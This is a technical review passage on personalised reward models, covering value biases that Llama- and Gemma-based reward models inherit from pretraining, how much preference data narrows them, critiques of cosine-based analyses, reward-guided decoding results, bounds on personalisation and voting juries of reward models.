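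In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference was systematic. They used the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, including the Skywork model behind Reward Basis Decomposition. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and used the models to score words from a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, that covers two broad dimensions of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

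When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups' rankings followed bell curves with the same spread, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The difference is relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both families. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

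The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, so the Llama-based models do not give agency words high scores in every context. The results for a second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as both the best and the worst thing, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity, which could reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly. Only words about care showed a clear reversal, with Gemma-based models ranking them higher as the best thing and lower as the worst.

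Public reward models also differ in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. In Christian and colleagues' 2025 study, the base model explained little of the similarity between reward models once the analysis adjusted for their rank on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But three of the four Gemma-based models ranked near the top, so this adjustment may have removed part of the base model's effect. Controlled training is a better way to test whether the base model causes the similarity.

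The choices made in building a pretrained reward model can also affect how it scores particular words. In the same 2025 study, the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first ranked "homosexuals" among its lowest-scoring tokens, along with fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, and that the reward model therefore learns to give the words themselves low scores.

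### The same difference in the language models

Christian and colleagues next looked at the language models from which developers build these reward models, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion dictionary. As in the reward models, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so it begins in pretraining. The comparison doesn't show which part of the pretraining data or method is responsible.

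They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model π₀ has a known best solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever use. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, a large reward for an answer nobody will see. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

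½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities under Gemma and Llama. The rare token's score falls to about 0.0000035. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure identified all ten as the main change.

"Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens for the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

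Other leanings may be common to many reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the answers to opinion-poll questions, converted the scores to probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched. The models differed much more in how closely they matched people overall, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 for PRISM's raters. Some of that variation could come from the size of the scores, since doubling every score makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the order of the answers. Elle's comparison doesn't separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data. But if all the models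 match a group poorly, switching between them may not help that group.

### How much training it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes the difference by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. One pair made two passes through about 77,000 choices collected by Skywork. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. It stopped narrowing before the models had finished their first pass through the data.

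The words whose scores changed most show the two models converging. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

Christian and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 choices from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the choices made little difference, but more choices left a smaller gap. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 choices or more. The estimate is rough because it rests on one reward model for each combination of base model and amount of data. The runs with more data also lasted longer, but extra steps alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because in the Skywork run it stopped narrowing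 before training was half done.

The estimate doesn't extend to every base model. A reward model trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. This preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data and may have grown, and a gap remained after 106,000 choices.

Even more data left a large gap in a pair of models trained with a different method. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, wanted reward models that work better on unfamiliar prompts. They keep the language model's original word-predicting layer beside the new reward head and minimise

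(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (text-generation loss)

The second term keeps the model able to write text, which stops its internal representation from drifting too far. With 400,000 training choices, adding this term raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73.4% to 79.8%. But the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed strikingly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 choices.

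Christian and colleagues consider it "conceivable" that preserving the base model's abilities also preserves its biases, and they call for more targeted experiments. They had no unregularised models trained on the same 630,000 choices for comparison, so the regulariser, the data or some other part of the training could be responsible for the biases that remain.

Two studies of language models give mixed evidence on how lasting such differences are. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured how models balance honesty against kindness when, for example, commenting on a friend's bad cake. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two feedback datasets with two methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and most differences between Qwen and Llama remained whichever dataset or method they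 used. The one exception was that, with one of the methods, all the models ended up with about the same balance between appearing informative and appearing kind.

The training method made a large difference in Liu, Xu and colleagues' *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They gave copies of Llama different degrees of preference for Democratic or Republican survey answers, then trained them further on an even mixture of both. Training the copies to imitate the answers removed the initial preference, whereas direct preference optimisation left it nearly intact. The formula for that method explains why. For two answers A and B, its loss depends on

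β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

If half the choices favour A and half favour B, the loss is smallest when the trained model keeps the same ratio between the two answers' probabilities as the starting model, π₀, including any bias in it. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has no π₀ in its loss, so the same balanced choices would push its scores for A and B together. A reward model can therefore lose a starting preference on questions that the choices cover, but is more likely to keep it on questions that they don't.

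### A small layer on a frozen model

Personalised reward models often learn from far fewer than 100,000 choices. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had about 2,500 training examples from 643 raters. Reward Basis Decomposition had roughly 27,000 training pairs on Community Alignment, judging by the 9,010 pairs in the fifth of the data reserved for testing. The base model's leanings may therefore survive in such models, but this is an inference, because neither Christian and colleagues nor Eldagla and colleagues measured agency and communion in a personalised reward model.

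The amounts of data are also not directly comparable, because Christian and colleagues adjusted the network's internal weights, while these personalised models train only a small layer on top of a frozen network. A small layer needs less data, but it can only use distinctions that the frozen embedding already makes. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a frozen Gemma model and found that it predicted 63.9% of choices after 40,000 examples and 63.8% after 400,000. When they trained the whole model, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1%. But their frozen model was an ordinary language model. The Skywork embeddings come from a model already trained to predict choices, so they may contain more of what a small layer needs.

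Preferences can still change when the embedding is frozen. In Reward Basis Decomposition, the ridge penalty shrinks the population direction toward zero, not toward the pretrained reward head. If the embedding represents agency and communion, and the raters' choices depend on them, the fitted baseline could reverse the pretrained model's preference between them. If the choices carry no information about a quality, the fitted baseline is neutral on it, whereas a baseline anchored to the pretrained head would keep the head's preference.

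The safest inference is that the pretrained model limits which differences between answers the baseline can detect. Researchers could test whether the pretrained model's leanings also carry over to the baseline by fitting population directions to the same choices on Llama-based and Gemma-based embeddings, then using each direction to score the agency and communion words.

### The population direction and the reward head

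Eldagla and colleagues tested how far their fitted baseline departs from the pretrained one. They argue that the population direction is distinct from the pretrained reward head, partly because the two are almost at right angles. They also subtracted the part of the population direction that points along the head and tested what was left, which they call the residual.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
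|---|---|---|
| Cosine between population direction and head | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of the head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of the population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of the residual | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Correlation between scores of residual and head | 0.55 | 0.08 |

A low cosine is weak evidence that two reward models have different preferences, because it weights all parts of the embedding equally, including those that hardly vary between answers. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1. One reward model adds them and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. But the correlation between their scores is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because the first number accounts for most of the variation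 in both. The models would disagree mainly about answers with an unusual second number.

The same thing happens with real embeddings. On PRISM, the residual is at exactly 90 degrees to the head, but their scores have a correlation of 0.55. The directions fitted to two random halves of the Community Alignment raters had a cosine of only 0.37 but gave very similar scores, so the low cosine doesn't suggest that the halves had different values.

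The cosine also depends on how researchers summarise the choices. Eldagla and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the rejected answers from that of the chosen ones, which gives a direction without any fitting. Its cosine with the head was 0.43 on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the fitted direction. Both methods used the same raters and choices, so the difference in cosine can't reflect a difference in values.

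Removing the head's component lowered accuracy on Community Alignment by 4.2 points, more than half of the population direction's 6.9-point lead over the head. Eldagla and colleagues write that removing it doesn't change the accuracy, but their results support this only for PRISM. On Community Alignment, the component makes up only 0.3% of the direction's squared length, but the correlations in the table imply that it produces about half of the variation in the scores. The baseline fitted there therefore contains a good deal of the pretrained model's judgement, despite having a cosine of only 0.05 with the head.

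The scores give better evidence of a real difference. The population direction predicts choices better than the head on both datasets. If the correlations describe score differences within pairs, and those differences follow bell curves centred on zero, the population direction and the head would rank about 28% of PRISM pairs and 23% of Community Alignment pairs in opposite orders. The corresponding figure for the two halves of raters is about 13%. Fitting to these raters therefore changes the baseline, but much less than the near-right angle suggests.

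### Naming what the direction rewards

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to identify what the population direction rewards. They made a direction for each of eleven named concepts, such as confidence and formatting, by averaging differences between the embeddings of answers written by Claude, as they had done for their simulated raters. They then measured the cosine similarity between each concept direction and the population direction fitted to 941 Community Alignment raters.

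Seven of the eleven concept directions, shown in the table, had larger cosines than nearly all of 10,000 random directions. The threshold for this was a little over 0.03. The last column gives the cosine between two versions of the same concept direction, made from example texts written by different language models.

| Concept | Population direction | Residual | Reward head | Two versions of the concept |
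|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.49 | – |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.46 | – |

The other four concepts (sycophancy, safety, values and creativity) were clearly related to the head but not to the population direction. Length doesn't explain the raters' choices, since they chose the answer with more words only 50.8% of the time.

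These cosines probably aren't accidents of the fitting procedure. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers and refitted the model, accuracy fell to chance and no concept passed the test. But the concept directions overlap heavily, so the seven results are not independent. The directions for safety and values, for example, have a cosine of 0.98.

After Eldagla and colleagues removed the head's component from the population direction, the first five concepts in their table kept at least 79% of their cosines, and fluency's rose slightly. This suggests that, contrary to their conclusion, the direction doesn't inherit most of its alignment with the concepts from its overlap with the head. But all these cosines have the weakness described above. A small cosine doesn't mean that a concept has little effect on the scores, so it would be more informative to measure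 how the scores change when an answer becomes more confident or better formatted.

They also compared the directions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features, and they listed the 50 that best matched each direction. The lists for the population direction and the head shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. This small overlap suggests that they reward different things, but Eldagla and colleagues don't report how many features the directions from the two halves of raters shared. If those lists also overlapped little, the method would be exaggerating differences in the same way as the cosine. The comparison also counts shared features without identifying what they represent.

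The concept directions depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts. Directions from two halves of one model's examples for a concept were nearly the same, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, but the average cosine between models was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two models' directions were partly opposite, even though both sets of examples looked correct on inspection.

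This can happen because the difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. If one model's repetitive answers also happened to be cheerful and the other's dull, the two directions would combine repetition with opposite tones. Such side effects matter when the cosines are small. The two versions of confidence have a cosine of 0.76, so each has a component of length 0.65 that the other lacks. That component alone could produce the 0.077 cosine with the population direction.

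When the second model wrote the examples, the concepts kept their order, but diversity no longer passed the test. The negative cosine for repetition appears to mean that raters dislike repetitive answers, but its sign could change if a different model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model they used or average each concept direction over several models before comparing it with a reward model.

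## From personalised scores to what a language model does

A personalised reward model affects people only through the answers a language model gives them. A developer with one reward model per rater can use each one to shape the answers that rater gets, or combine them all to choose one answer for everyone.

When raters have their own models, the baseline fills in the preferences their choices don't reveal, and its influence should fade as they supply more data. When the developer combines the models, the baseline affects every vote, so a preference built into it can look like agreement among many people.

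### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual raters' choices. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety tasks. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated raters in PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, but stayed largely stable after training on the human raters in Reddit TL;DR.

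The preferences in P-SOUPS, such as for a particular style, have little to do with whether a calculation is right or a request is dangerous, so the new training did little to preserve what the pretrained model had learned about either. Training started from the pretrained model, but nothing pulled the individual models back toward it.

Dong and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models, not the behaviour of language models trained on their scores. The losses appeared in two datasets, both simulated. Any narrow fine-tuning might do similar damage, so it would be useful to compare against a pooled model fine-tuned on the same choices.

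### Bounds on personalisation

Some things should not vary with a rater's taste, such as whether a proof is valid or whether the model helps someone plan an attack. A shared baseline can encode these standards, but one fitted as an average across raters may neither reward nor penalise answers to dangerous requests if no rater has judged one.

Shrinkage is a poor safeguard by itself, because the pull toward the baseline is meant to weaken as data accumulates. A rater who kept choosing instructions for violence would eventually get a reward model that favoured such instructions. Preventing this requires a cap on how far the reward model can move from the baseline, however much data the rater provides. Efron and Morris's cap worked in the opposite direction, by limiting how far shrinkage could move an estimate toward the average.

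Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose limits in three tiers:

1. The company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
2. That company, or one that builds a product on the model, adds its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on whether to legalise cannabis.
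3. Users choose what they like within those limits.

No lower tier can override a higher one. A user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. Kirk and colleagues argue that unlimited personalisation could reinforce people's biases, divide societies and make it easier to produce abuse or targeted disinformation.

But whoever sets the bounds also sets some of the values. Kirk and colleagues call setting bounds "inherently a normative decision", and their own example, allowing different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, is a political position. The first tier depends on national law, so it could enforce a ban on criticising the government in a country that had one. For legal content, Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles companies should use to set the bounds.

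This is hard to reconcile with their complaint about a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters define good answers for everyone. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. Their framework could let a few companies define good answers instead.

Abandoning explicit bounds wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still choose the baseline, the embedding and the penalty. People can read and dispute a written rule more easily than a preference hidden in 4,096 weights. The objection therefore supports narrow bounds under public control more than it supports having none.

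### Accurate scores and the text they produce

Nearly all the evidence on personalised reward models measures how accurately they rank existing answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that accuracy carries over to a language model guided by their scores.

They compared six personalisation methods, including LoRe, PAL and Variational Preference Learning, with pooled reward models. Training a separate language model for each user would cost too much, they argue, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model proposes several possible next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

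log π(token | text so far) + λ · r_u(token | text so far)

Here π is the language model's probability, r_u is the rater's reward model and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

Their first test measured "policy accuracy", the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score is higher for the answer the rater chose. They then compared the methods' ranking by reward-model accuracy with their ranking by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on Reddit TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the size of the language model. At a τ of 0.08, the two rankings agree on the order of 54% of pairs of methods, and at 0.31 they agree on about two-thirds.

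On Reddit, for example, LoRe had a reward-model accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. A method with a separate small network for each rater had a reward-model accuracy of 77%, but its policy accuracy was 50% to 55%, worse than the language model's 62% to 65% without guidance.

These correlations are imprecise because each dataset had only about eight methods to compare, some of them not personalised. The main PRISM results also used only one test pair from each of 139 new raters, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. This noise would lower the measured correlation even if the true relationship were strong. Policy accuracy is also measured on answers that the language model didn't write, so it doesn't show whether the model's own answers suit the rater.

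For a more direct test, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. They trained the reward models to score the real title above the title of a similar paper. The language model then wrote a title, and the team measured how many words it shared with the real one using ROUGE-1, a standard score. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

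| Guidance | Reward-model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in accuracy between the pooled model and LoRe had no effect on the titles. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.15. Putting a few of the researcher's past examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters.

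Pref-LaMP is an imperfect test of personal taste. A title can be wrong regardless of the author's style because it describes another paper, which may be why the pooled reward model did so well. Past examples may also help by showing what titles in the author's field look like.

The experiment exposes a problem with letting a reward model judge text it helped to produce. The pooled reward model's guidance improved 99.9% of the titles by the model's own scores, but word overlap rose by only half a point.

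Reward-guided decoding may suit these models especially poorly, since they have to score unfinished text after being trained on whole answers. Ma and colleagues tested two other uses, choosing the best of several complete answers and reinforcement learning. The rank correlations between their benchmark and the results were 0.26 and 0.37, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for six reward models, which is too few for a precise estimate.

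Human judgements of personalised text are also discouraging. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave language models relevant facts about a user and asked people to compare the personalised answers with generic ones. The judges found the personalised answer no better in 54.6% of cases. Language models acting as judges gave inflated scores. The user histories came from an existing dataset, so the human judges were not the users and may have missed improvements the users would have noticed.

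Gains of half a point or one point in held-out accuracy, like those of Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM and Reddit, are therefore weak evidence that people would receive better answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores, which may matter in reinforcement learning, as Raj's experiment suggests. For the same reasons, a failure to improve accuracy doesn't prove that personalisation would leave the text unchanged. To find out whether the new answers are better, developers need to ask the raters themselves.

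### A jury of reward models

The second use of personal reward models is to make a collective decision. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes treating them as a jury whose membership changes as society's values change:

1. Learn shared reward directions and individual weights with a method like LoRe, but allow negative weights.
2. For each prompt, have a language model draft varied answers. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
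3. Later, ask new people a small selection of the original questions. Keep the shared directions fixed, fit only the new people's weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman aims to prevent value lock-in, where an AI system keeps applying the values of the time when it was trained. An explicit vote also lets people inspect how each juror ranked the answers and change the jury or the voting rule.

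Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each juror's tastes were represented by weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the typical weights by hand, giving 16th-century jurors more concern for authority and purity and 21st-century jurors more for equality. The fitted reward models ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the jurors' true weights.

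Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under every rule. Mixed juries did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, two rules that rely on first choices elected the 16th-century jury's favourite more often than any other answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts wins in head-to-head contests, usually elected the 20th-century jury's favourite. So the voting rule can decide whose values win, even when everyone's preferences are known.

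These simulations show that the procedure works when the shared directions are correct. Freedman supplied those directions, so the simulations don't test whether developers can learn them from people.

Freedman also derives a limit on how far the jury's values can lag behind the population's. If values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury includes people from the last k rounds, the delay adds at most (k − 1)δ/2 to the error. With five rounds, that is 2δ. Including more rounds gives a larger jury, which reduces sampling error, but makes its members' views older. Errors in estimating the jurors' weights add a third term.

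The limit applies only to values that the fixed directions can represent. New jurors can't express a moral concern that falls outside those directions, so updating the weights can leave part of the old baseline locked in.

### What the jury represents

Eldagla, Freedman and colleagues found no reliable predictive gain from individual deviations on PRISM or Community Alignment. If a jury's deviations are all zero, its members rank every answer identically, and any sensible voting rule picks the answer that the population direction scores highest. A jury of thirty is then equivalent to one pooled reward model, so its unanimity is not evidence of whether people agree.

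If the deviations are noise, the jury will appear divided even when the raters agree. Suppose answer A's baseline score is one point higher than answer B's, and the error that each juror's deviation adds to that difference is random, with a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of jurors will vote for B even if no rater prefers it.

Freedman's fitting step makes noisy votes more likely because its ridge penalty pulls a new juror's weights toward zero rather than toward those of an average rater. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the juror's ranking, so a juror fitted to five choices can vote as decisively as one fitted to five hundred.

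Pulling jurors toward an average causes the opposite problem. In the earlier brevity example, tastes have mean 1 and variance 1, so about 16% of raters prefer long answers. The table shows how many jurors would vote for long answers, where V is the error variance of each rater's own estimate.

| V | True share preferring long answers | Jurors using own estimates | Jurors using shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
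| 4 | 16% | 33% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 19% | 13% |

Unshrunk estimates overstate disagreement because noise adds to the real spread of tastes. Shrunk estimates are more accurate on average for individuals, but they understate disagreement. When there are few choices to estimate from, a sixth of the population is almost unrepresented on the jury.

Using the square root of the usual shrinkage weight would restore the correct spread. For V = 4, the weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, and 16% of jurors vote for long answers. But the average squared error for individuals rises from 0.8 to 1.1, so the shrinkage that best serves each person differs from the one that best represents the population. The corrected jury has the right proportions, but its votes still don't reliably show which raters belong to the minority.

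Freedman suggests that a jury may also be harder to exploit than one reward model, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one juror must still score well with the others. That requires jurors with different flaws, but these jurors all use the same embedding and shared directions, so a mistake in either can distort all their scores.

### Matching the split without identifying people

Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibrated rewards do not require estimating each rater's tastes, because their small set of reward models only has to match the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair.

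Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A. A single model that always ranks A first has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Three equally weighted models, two of which prefer A, have an error of about 0.001. Halpern and colleagues build the set by training one model at a time on the disagreement that the existing models don't capture, then adjusting all the models' weights.

On four datasets, including Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that always picks the same winner. A pooled Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% split, as the earlier example of detailed and concise answers showed. The advantage of a set is that each reward model can guide a different version of the language model, so the less popular answer sometimes appears.

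Who benefits depends on how the developer uses the set. One option is to pick a version at random for each request. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, the answers can be split 60/40 to match, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people get the one they want. Giving everybody A would satisfy 60%. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing several answers or letting users choose a version, which could serve the minority without guessing who belongs to it.

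The method needs several people to judge the same pair, so it can't use most of PRISM's choices. It also treats every split as a difference in preferences. If raters choose between two answers at random, the result looks the same as two equal camps with firm and opposite views. The models could therefore match the split despite the null result for individual deviations, but that result leaves open whether they represent lasting points of view.

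Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly to limit the risks of extreme personalisation, citing Kirk and colleagues' argument for bounds. They also prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the raters unusually often while keeping the set approximately calibrated. This bound excludes models for having unpopular preferences rather than harmful ones, so it could remove a model with a rare but harmless taste and keep one with a harmful taste that many raters share.
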